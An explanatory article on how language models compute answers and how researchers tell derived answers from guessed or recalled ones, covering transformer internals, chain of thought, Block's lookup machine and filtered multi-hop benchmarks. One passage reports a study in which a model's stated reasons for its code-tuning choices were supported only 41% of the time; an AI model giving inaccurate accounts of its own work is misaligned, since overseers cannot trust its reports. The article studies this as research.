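# Distinguishing internal computation from lucky output in language models

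## How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build their replies by running such a program repeatedly, adding one word or fragment each time. A model can arrive at a correct answer in different ways. Given "226 - 68 =", it might calculate 158 from the two numbers, reproduce that exact line from its training text, or print a number that often follows an equals sign and happens to be right. The output is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers either test the model with carefully altered questions or examine the numbers it computes along the way, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Both approaches require some understanding of how the model gets from the question to the answer.

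### One pass through the layers

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its behaviour also depends on a very large set of other numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 8 billion parameters. It is a useful example because *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) traces the prompt "226 - 68 =" through it.

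The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units a model works with. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a number. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and each whole number from 0 to 1,000 has its own token. The prompt therefore becomes four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The answer, 158, is also a single token.

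Next the model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of 4,096 numbers. There are now four lists, one for each position in the prompt. At this stage, the list at the equals sign is just the standard list for that token and contains no information about 226 or 68. The model makes its prediction from this last position, so any information it uses from the rest of the prompt must reach that position first.

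The lists then pass through 32 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that most interpretability researchers now use. They treat the list at each position as a running total, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

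Each layer has two parts, attention and the MLP, and the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. Because layers only add, the stream at any depth is the original token list plus everything the layers so far have contributed. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. This makes it easier for researchers to remove or replace one contribution and see how the answer changes. A model's activations at a given layer and position are the numbers it computes there.

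Attention moves information between positions. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 32 attention heads, which work independently. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream, each a short list of numbers. To update the equals sign, the head compares the query there with the key at that position and at every earlier one, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products. A larger sum gives a position more weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weights determine how much information the head takes from each position, and the values contain that information. The head averages the values using these weights, transforms the average and adds it to the stream at the equals sign.

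Nikankin and colleagues found three heads that copy information to the equals sign in the subtraction prompt. One in layer 2 copies from the operator, one in layer 15 from the second number, and one in layer 16 from the first. The model uses these three heads for all four basic operations. Subtraction needs only three more, and together these six of the model's 1,024 heads account for nearly all of its performance on subtraction, provided the MLPs stay in place.

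The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a block of neurons that processes each position separately. In Llama 3 8B, it turns the 4,096 numbers at a position into 14,336 values, one per neuron. Each neuron responds to some pattern in its input and adds its own fixed list of numbers to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and makes number tokens in that range more likely. It does not single out 158, but the effects of many such neurons overlap there. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce these effects at the equals sign, after the heads have brought the two numbers together.

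After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list at the last position by another table and gets one score for each of the 128,000 tokens. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of 158 is 2 higher than that of 148, then 158 is about 7.4 times as probable, regardless of the other logits. The program that runs the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. With a random draw, whether the model prints the right answer can be a matter of luck. If the right answer is 158 and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the model will print it three times in ten on average. The computation inside the model is the same whether the draw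 produces 158 or a wrong answer.

### Answering at once and answering in steps

Each pass through a language model's layers produces one token. To generate more than one token, the program running the model appends the new token to the text and runs the model again on the result. If a model answers "226 - 68 =" with 158 and writes nothing first, it has to produce the answer in a single pass.

This limits what the model can do. A layer performs many operations in parallel, but it cannot use results from later layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the number of layers limits how many steps that depend on one another a model can perform in a single pass. Written working, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer (also called chain of thought), lifts this limit. Each written token goes back in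 as input, so a result from the last layer of one pass is available to the first layer of the next. With T written tokens, the number of dependent steps can rise to T. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can then solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe the written tokens as a kind of state that the model carries forward. Their examples of problems that need such a state include deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network and tracking a machine that changes state with each symbol it receives. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer that answers immediately can solve these problems in general. Allowing written tokens helps very little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length,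 but it helps a good deal if their number grows in proportion to that length. All these theorems concern questions of ever-increasing length, so they leave open whether a particular model can solve a particular short problem without writing out the steps.

Finding out how much a model can compute without writing out steps requires testing it. Multiplication shows the limit quite sharply. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right with no written working, but even frontier models can't do five-digit ones unless they can write out steps.

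Writing the steps out helps partly because each step can be something the model already does well. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of 7 × 26. A model could write 7 × 2 = 14, then 14 × 10 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and finally 140 + 42 = 182. These steps use only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition. A model trained on only those three operations could therefore answer, even though its training included no examples of a one-digit number times a two-digit one. To answer immediately, it might have to learn the larger multiplication as a separate task.

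A language model can compute intermediate results without writing them down. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave the open model DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations, such as "ab is 51, da is 2ab - 21, what is 3da - 79?" The route to the answer runs from 51 to 102, then 81, then 243, then 164. They looked for these values by applying the model's final scoring table to the stream at every layer, as though each layer were the last, and checking which numbers scored highest. Across 500 problems without written working, the values appeared at the position of the answer, with the early quantities in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. When the model did write out its steps, each value appeared in the stream just before the place where the model wrote it.

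Written working is output like any other, and a model's final answer may not depend on a step it has written, even if that step is sensible.

Some newer designs combine features of both ways of answering. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that take extra steps entirely within their hidden activations, for example by feeding lists of numbers back in where an ordinary model would feed back a word. The number of layers doesn't limit how many steps such a model can take, and the model doesn't write those steps out as text. Researchers know much less about the internal workings of these models than about those of ordinary transformers.

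### What training rewards

None of this machinery has arithmetic built into it. The parameters start out as random numbers. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, training then consists of showing the model snippets of text, having it predict the next word, and nudging the parameters so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. The quantity that the nudges reduce is the cross-entropy loss, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes out as a sum over every token in the training text:

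loss = − Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the text contains the line "226 - 68 = 158". If the model gives 158 a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11. The loss depends only on this probability, not on how the model arrived at it, so a stored copy of the line and a working method of subtraction lead to the same loss on that token if they make 158 equally probable.

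Learning a method has the advantage of also lowering the loss on subtractions the model has not seen before, but this may not always be enough to make the model learn one. There are only 45,451 subtractions in which both numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 300 and the result is not negative, so a model with 8 billion parameters might memorize the answers instead.

Simpler patterns also help a model predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, in which the token list goes straight to the final scoring table. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every full-sized transformer also contains this direct path, and its layers add to the path's output. At the end of "226 - 68 =", the direct path uses only the equals sign, so it can only favour tokens that commonly follow an equals sign.

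Developers usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the attempts that earn a reward. In a controlled experiment on multiplication, *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) used training text in which only a minority of the examples, 10% or 25% in some runs, included the full schoolbook working. The models got almost nothing right after next-token training, but reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to 100%. However, a reward for a correct final answer, which is common in mathematics, does not depend on how the model reached that answer, and neither did the next-token loss.

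A test score doesn't show how a model reached its answers either. Nikankin and colleagues also tested Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, on arithmetic with numbers up to 300. It got 75% of divisions right and 4% of subtractions. The division score alone could mislead, because the test used whole-number division, where 45 ÷ 4 counts as 11. The answer is 0 whenever the first number is smaller than the second, which is the case in half of all the prompts, so a program that printed 0 every time would have scored about 50%. GPT-J, another model of similar size, shows the same gap, with 64% on division and 9% on subtraction.

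Llama 3 8B gets 96% of its subtractions right, which it could not do by always giving the same answer. But this accuracy does not show how the model computes its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, points out that two models can give identical outputs for identical inputs and compute them in radically different ways. One may rely on features of the problem that hold everywhere, and the other on a shortcut that works only for questions like those in the test. The full set of parameters and activations does not by itself explain the computation, because nobody can tell by inspecting billions of numbers how the model will respond to a new prompt.

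The difference matters in practice because people mostly use models on questions that no test contained. If a model reaches 158 through the intermediate results that the subtraction requires (roughly what it means to derive an answer), we have good reason to expect 157 for "226 - 69 =", even if no one has ever written that line down. We don't have that reason if the model has only stored the first line.

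## What it means for an answer to be derived

Stored answers and working methods are not the only causes of a correct answer, and some of the others are harder to classify.

### Four causes of a correct answer

The simplest cause of a lucky correct answer is frequency. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" often follows "was born in" in its training text. If Doe happens to have been born there, the answer is right. It is also guessable, meaning the model gives it even without the decisive part of the question (here, the name).

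In recall, the model uses the whole question to retrieve an answer it stored during training. A rule of thumb uses only part of the question and narrows the options without determining the answer. An algorithm is a procedure whose steps lead from the question to the answer for every question of a given kind.

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) separates the first three causes for simple facts. In its main example, a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. Earlier research on fact recall used 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of them probably rest on rules of thumb, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized. They also found that the MLPs in the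 middle layers matter most in exact recall, while guesses and rules of thumb depend heavily on late MLPs at the last position.

How a model arrives at an answer can also depend on its training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model whose training data included three school mathematics problems of some type with one whose data included 10,000. The first may have to work out the next problem, while the second may be able to complete a familiar pattern.

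These causes often combine. Someone who multiplies 7 × 26 on paper follows an algorithm but recalls that 7 × 6 is 42. So recall at one step doesn't show that the final answer was recalled.

### A definition in four parts

A model derives its answers over a stated range of questions if four conditions hold:

1. The model's activations represent the intermediate results that the question requires.
2. Those representations cause the answer.
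3. If the question were different, the intermediate results would differ accordingly, and so would the answer.
4. This holds throughout the range.

The answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is Austin, and the required intermediate result is Texas, which the question never mentions. Researchers call such an unstated intermediate item a bridge entity. A model could represent Texas because the question mentions Dallas, but still get Austin from a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The second condition excludes this kind of shortcut, which bypasses the required intermediate result. A model could also represent Texas for every American city and answer Austin on that basis. Texas would then cause the answer, but the third condition would fail because the model would still represent Texas if the question were about Miami.

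The third condition is the easiest to test without looking inside the model. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies it to models that solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. If a small edit changes the meaning of a problem and the model still gives the old answer, it probably remembered that answer. But a change in the answer doesn't show that the model computed intermediate results or that those results changed.

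The fourth condition is needed because a procedure can work for some questions and fail for others. A model might subtract correctly for numbers up to 300 and make mistakes above that, in which case it derives its answers only in the lower range. The researcher chooses the range but usually can't test every question in it. This matters because many different rules fit any finite set of answers.

The weakest word in the definition is "requires", because different methods reach the same answer through different intermediate results. Schoolbook subtraction finds 226 - 68 = 158 by borrowing twice and computing 16 - 8 and 11 - 6, but one can also subtract 70 from 226 to get 156 and then add 2. Anyone who claims that a model derives its answers therefore has to name the intermediate results, and failing to find one set doesn't rule out another. Rules of thumb make this harder. The neuron in Llama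 3 8B that responds to results between 150 and 180 depends on both numbers and helps cause the answer, but "between 150 and 180" isn't a step in any standard method of subtraction. Whether many such rules together amount to derivation depends on which intermediate results one accepts and on how well the rules work outside familiar cases.

Nwadike and colleagues set a stricter standard, describing reasoning as a search in which the current intermediate result determines both what to do next and when to stop. Because a single pass has a fixed number of layers, they look for reasoning in written steps. By their standard, going from Dallas to Texas to Austin in one pass wouldn't count. That seems too strict for separating a worked-out answer from a lucky one, since many calculations have a fixed number of steps. Their standard is more useful for open-ended problems, such as finding a proof.

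### Does a next-token predictor derive anything?

There is a popular argument that no language model could meet the definition. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Training adjusts a model to give high probability to the next token in its training text.
2. What the trained model does, at every step, is assign probabilities to possible next tokens.
3. These probabilities reflect regularities in the training text, and nothing in training enforces the rules of logic or arithmetic.
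4. So when a model prints a correct answer, it does so because that answer was likely to come next.
5. An answer that a model gives because it was likely is not a derived answer.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, defends something close to the conclusion that language models derive nothing. He describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that assigns to each context x a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the next token. On this view, what people call reasoning is a regularity in κ. If t(x) is a logically equivalent rewording of x, the distributions for x and t(x) should be nearly the same. If y follows from x by a rule of logic, κ(y | x) should be close to 1. Training does not guarantee that either condition holds, and models often violate both.

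The first premise is out of date for chatbots, because developers also train them with rewards. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare this change in training to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started improving it for play. They infer that a model trained to answer questions is more than a next-token predictor. They may be right about the model's purpose, but the reward is the same whether the model remembers an answer or derives it.

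The more serious problem is that "likely" has two meanings in the last two premises. It can mean that the answer is common in the training text, or that the model gives it a high probability. If a model derives 158 by subtracting, it then gives 158 a high probability, because it can't print an answer reliably any other way. The answer is likely in the second sense because the model derived it. Premise 4 is true in that sense, but premise 5 is true only if "likely" means common in the training text.

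Calculating can be the best way to predict. Suppose the training text contains many subtractions that never repeat, and the next token is the answer to one of them, 158. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 300 has a loss of 5.7 on that token. If it narrows the answer to between 150 and 180, its loss falls to 3.4. If it also computes the last digit, 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and the loss is 1.1. A model that subtracts correctly can bring the loss close to zero. Training to predict text therefore favours calculation wherever simpler methods leave some loss, though the model may not learn to calculate.

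Højer's formalism also leaves open how a model gets from a context to its probabilities, because a kernel specifies only which probabilities go with which context. A table of stored answers and a program that subtracts could have the same kernel, so calling a model a kernel doesn't settle which of the two it resembles. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term Redescription Fallacy for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks some ability because it can be described in humbler terms. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point with two models, one good at baseball history and the other at baking. Both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why the first is bad at baking.

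Training doesn't guarantee that a model derives its answers, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it did. How common something is in text also affects answers that shouldn't depend on it. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks with a mechanical solution, such as decoding a message in which every letter has been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of these messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the test on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to write out its reasoning. Its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable.

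Both models are old now, but their results count against both extremes. The accuracy of a model that only decoded letters wouldn't depend on how natural the message sounded. A model that only produced likely text would almost never get the answer right when it was an improbable string of words, but o1 did so nearly half the time. Most likely, both models did some decoding, and a bias toward ordinary sentences corrected some of their errors and caused others.

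### A machine that only looks things up

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would answer everything correctly and derive nothing. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time the user types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches everything so far and prints the next line. It could converse sensibly on any subject for an hour, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

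When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, this machine prints "Austin", and when asked about Miami, it prints "Tallahassee". Its answers change with the question as they should, for every question anyone could type in an hour. But the machine fails the first condition because nothing in the lookup stands for Texas. If the programmers had stored "Texas, so Austin" as the reply, the machine would contain the word Texas, but it would fail the second condition because changing that word to Florida would not change "Austin".

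The result changes if we replace the list with two tables, one matching cities to states and the other matching states to capitals, and have the machine use the output of the first to search the second. It now looks up Texas and then uses Texas to find Austin. By the four-part definition, this answer is derived because it depends on the intermediate result, even though each step is a lookup. Derivation requires much less than intelligence, so even a machine this simple can do it.

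The usual objection to Block's example is that nobody could build it. Block considered an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations for a one-hour test, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence simply means the capacity to respond sensibly. If his opponents add that an intelligent system must do this without becoming so large, they have put a condition on how it works inside, which is what he wanted them to concede.

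For real models, however, size is good evidence against a stored table of answers. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports the argument that a compact and efficient program with the same conversational ability would need representations of abstract concepts and a capacity for reasoning, because nothing else could explain its small size. Its author is reluctant to treat this as a test for consciousness. The argument is simpler for arithmetic. There are about 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model that can add any such pair hasn't stored all the answers. The argument doesn't apply to subtractions up to 300, which a model could memorize. It also rules out only a complete table. Block suggested that a smaller set of stored conversations plus a "bag of tricks" might do about as well as most people, and a model that combines recall with rules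 of thumb is such a system.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rejects Block's conclusion for another reason. Someone could produce the table automatically by converting a program that models a human mind, step by step, into a faster program that only looks things up. If the original was intelligent, he argues, we can't just assume that the converted version isn't. This is a reasonable worry about intelligence, but it matters less for derivation, because the conversion kept the original program's answer and discarded the step that worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

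### Lucky answers and unexplained answers

Philosophers have long debated what separates knowledge from being right by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells Bertrand Russell's example of a person who looks at a clock showing noon when it is in fact noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person's belief is true and they have a good reason for it, but most people would deny that it is knowledge. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963.

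One response is the safety condition, under which a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Anyone who had looked at the stopped clock a few minutes earlier would have formed a false belief, so the belief that it was noon was not safe.

Arithmetic creates a difficulty because 226 - 68 is necessarily 158, so a belief that it is 158 can't be false, even if it came from rolling dice. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard's solution is to look at what else the same method would have led the person to believe, and dice could easily have given 157. This is a good reason to define derivation over a range of questions, since we can learn very little about a method from a single correct answer.

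Luck and derivation are different. Block's machine derives nothing, but it is never lucky, because its method gives sensible replies to everything. A derived answer can also be lucky. A model might carry out every step of a subtraction, give the right answer a low probability, and still print it by a random draw. The intermediate results would have helped cause the answer, but the model could easily have printed a wrong one.

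An answer can also be unexplained without being lucky. Most people can't explain how a calculator works, but its answers are still reliable. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model chose settings to make programs run faster and gave a reason for each choice. The choices helped 72% of the time, but measurements supported the stated reasons only 41% of the time. On one program, the model aimed to reduce cache misses (failed attempts to find data in the processor's fast memory). The program got slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. The paper calls this epistemic luck, but it also suggests that the model had learned sound habits from its training text, in which case the successes weren't mere luck. Any one success might still have been lucky, since 28% of the choices didn't help, but a wrong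 explanation wouldn't make it lucky. The pattern reversed when the same study had a model adjust the training of a neural network. In that experiment, 90% of the model's diagnoses held up, but only 60% of its changes helped.

### Understanding as a matter of degree

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with three levels of understanding. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a model has one internal representation that connects many descriptions of the same thing. At the next level, the model connects such representations into facts about the world and can keep track of changes. The highest is principled understanding, in which the model has found a compact rule that covers many facts and no longer needs to store them separately.

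Their example of the lowest level is a pattern of activations in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers at Anthropic set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern does so in ordinary use, because it never reaches such values on its own.

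Beckmann and Queloz argue against the deflationary view, on which a language model only matches surface patterns in text. In the simplest version of this view, the model counts which words tend to follow which others, and so resembles Block's machine. Their best evidence against it is grokking, in which a network seems only to memorize its training examples for a long time, then quite suddenly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as one would expect if a rule had replaced stored answers. Nwadike and colleagues don't count even this as reasoning, because a compact rule needn't involve any search. This is mostly a disagreement about the word "reasoning", and grokking still counts against the view that prediction can only lead to memorized patterns.

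A more careful deflationary view, which allows for complicated rules of thumb as well as word counts, is much harder to refute. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models contain many such rules, which continue to operate alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) take a similar position on models that write out their steps. They think the comparison with parrots should be dropped, but describe these models' reasoning as brittle. If one model can recall, apply rules of thumb and derive, it is more useful to ask what produces its answers on a particular task, over a particular range of inputs, than to ask whether "the model" reasons.

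### Five properties that researchers can test

No single experiment tests all four conditions. Each family of methods tests for one property, and an answer can have that property without being derived.

| Property | Test | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Not guessable | Remove the decisive part of the question and see whether the model still gives the answer | The model recalled the answer to the full question |
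| Consistent | Change the question and see whether the answer changes, or stays the same, as it should | The model works like Block's machine |
| Decodable | Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict an intermediate result from the activations | The model never uses that result |
| Used | Replace the activations that carry the result and see whether the answer changes accordingly | The result is one influence among many, and the rest are shortcuts |
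| Algorithmic | Propose an algorithm and see whether changes to the model's internal states have the effects it predicts | The match is trivial, because a researcher with enough freedom can match almost any system to almost any algorithm |

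## Ruling out guessing and recall

A correct answer is good evidence of derivation only if the model was unlikely to reach it another way. Researchers can make guessing and recall unlikely by choosing questions carefully. This method doesn't require access to the model's activations, so it works even on commercial models whose outputs are all that outsiders can see.

### The arithmetic of luck

Suppose a model derives a share k of its answers on a test and guesses the rest, and each guess has a probability g of being right. The model's accuracy is then k + (1 − k)g, and the part of its correct answers that it derived is:

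derived share of correct answers = k ÷ (k + (1 − k)g)

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time (g = 0.25). If a model derives 60% of its answers and guesses the rest, it gets 70% right, and it derived about 86% of those correct answers (0.6 ÷ 0.7). A model that derives 5% of its answers gets 29% right, but it derived only 17% of those. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of derivation when the test is hard for the model.

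Open-ended questions usually make g much smaller. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 300 and the model guesses evenly, g is 1/301, and with k at 0.6 the derived share rises to 99.8%. But always printing the most common answer works better than guessing evenly, so g depends on how common that answer is. In the whole-number division test on which Pythia-6.9B did so well, half the answers were 0, so g could be as high as 0.5, which is worse than on a four-option test.

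Researchers know the accuracy but not k, so they rearrange the formula: k = (accuracy − g) ÷ (1 − g). This estimates the share of answers the model didn't guess. It can't separate derived answers from recalled ones, because both raise accuracy in the same way.

Some models often decline to answer when they don't know, so they make fewer lucky guesses. If a model guesses on only a share h of the questions it can't answer, the second term in the formula becomes (1 − k)hg. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures something close to h in its factual knowledge test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4% on this measure in autumn 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 11%. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for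 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Suppose a model can work out 60% of the answers (k = 0.6) and its guesses are right 25% of the time (g = 0.25). If it guesses on 4% of the remaining questions (h = 0.04), 99.3% of its correct answers are derived. If it guesses on 59% of them (h = 0.59), the share is 91%. The true rate of guessing is slightly higher than the firm's figures, which leave out lucky guesses because they count as correct answers. A model that guesses often can still know a lot, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, with the second-highest accuracy on the same test.

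### Three filters

The test question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is a poor one, and any one of three filters would remove it. The bridge entity is 1984, the year she was born, and the answer is the United States, because Los Angeles hosted the Games that year.

The first filter is to remove the part of the question that determines the answer, here by replacing the name with "someone", and ask again. The question no longer has a definite answer, but a model that has to give one will probably choose the United States, which has hosted the Summer Games most often. If the model still gives the right answer, that answer is guessable, and the researcher discards the question. One reply isn't enough when the model samples its tokens at random, so it is better to ask several times or read off the answer's probability.

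A test that removes only the name would miss another shortcut. If the researcher keeps the name and removes the Olympics, the model may still answer "the United States" because Johansson is American.

A model could pass every deletion test and still have learned the answer from a text that mentions both Johansson and the United States. The second filter therefore checks whether the subject and the answer appear together in the training text. The researcher lists the names each goes by, searches the text for them, and discards the question if any document contains both the subject and the answer. The rule is strict, since the document might be about something else, but training can link two names that often appear together, which would give the model a shortcut. If the two never appear in the same document, such a link has no obvious source.

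The third filter keeps only questions whose answers nobody has published, such as sums of large random numbers, unpublished research problems, or questions about invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. A researcher might teach a model that an imaginary person comes from Dallas, then ask for the capital of that person's state. No document could have linked that person to Austin.

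The models in this study succeeded when they had to combine an invented fact with a real one. This is strong evidence that they did combine the facts, because the design leaves few other explanations. They failed when both facts were invented, but that doesn't show they can't combine two real facts. Models may store facts from a short round of extra training differently from facts that appeared many times in ordinary text.

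### SOCRATES

Yang and colleagues applied the first two filters in SOCRATES, a 2024 set of 7,232 two-step questions. They chose kinds of fact in which the subject and the answer seldom appear together, searched a large body of public training text, and removed the questions whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. They also removed questions that a model could answer correctly from only part of the wording.

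They then tested 41 models and counted a question only if the model could answer each of its two steps separately. For the Johansson question, that would mean knowing when she was born and who hosted the 1984 Games. A wrong answer to the full question then shows a failure to combine the two facts rather than ignorance of one of them.

GPT-4o combined the facts 7.6% of the time when it had to answer at once and 92.8% of the time when it could write out its steps. Success also depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity. The best models answered about 80% of questions correctly when it was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. The bridge entity also appeared more often in the models' activations on the kinds of question they did well on. So there was no general answer to whether a model could do two-step questions, even for a single model and format.

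Without the filters, the models scored about three times as high. An ordinary set of two-step questions would have made them seem far better at combining facts than the filtered questions suggest.

The search for shared documents is limited because most developers keep their training text secret. Yang and colleagues had to use public text as a substitute, and a pair of names missing from it may still occur in the actual training text. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its developers published its training text along with copies of the model from successive points in training. Yang and colleagues tested these copies and found that the ability to combine facts emerged during training. The filter had covered OLMo's training text, so stored pairings are an unlikely explanation for this ability.

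### Newer models on two and three steps

The 7.6% figure is now mostly of historical interest. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models current at the end of 2025 on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The models had to answer immediately, and any text before the answer counted as an error.

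| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best setting) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. It contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model about 300 more positions at which to compute. The numbers are the same every time and the model doesn't write them, so it can't use them to feed results from its last layer back into its first, as it could by writing out its working. All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

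Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. With g at 0.05, the formula implies that at least 94% of the correct two-step answers Gemini 3 Pro gave without filler were not guesses. For GPT-4 the figure could be as low as 51%, and it did no better on three-step questions than it would have by guessing.

Recall is harder to exclude here. Greenblatt relied on pairing unrelated facts and did not search the training text, though very few documents can have linked Tesla's age at death to radon. With Gemini 3 Pro, hidden reasoning is another worry, because the model has no setting that turns reasoning off. To work around this, Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than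 10%. The poor results on four-step questions are evidence against such inflation, since a model that was writing out its steps should have answered those correctly too.

Missing facts do not explain the models' errors on the combined questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, yet it did worse on the combined questions than the older Opus 4. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question several times, it answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of those with four steps. With the tables provided, the model only has to find a row and look up the result in the next table, much like the two-table version of Block's machine. The hard part seems to be retrieving a second fact from memory when the first exists only as an intermediate result.

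In January 2023, Leo Gao suggested that models would still struggle three years later to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died, unless they could write out their steps. When Greenblatt revisited this prediction, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. This alone doesn't rule out recall, because the question had been public for years and its answer may have been in the training data. But one leaked question can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro also got 89% of a large set of similar sums right.

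The opposite happened with Gao's harder question, which asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler, but was right only 36% of the time on similar questions. Either its success on Gao's question was partly luck, or that question was unusually easy.

### Problems that nobody has published

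To test more capable systems, researchers can ask experts for new problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers, as far as they knew, were not publicly available. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Where the natural answer was a formula, they supplied values for the quantities in it and asked for a number, which makes a lucky guess extremely unlikely. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right, and 46 without web search.

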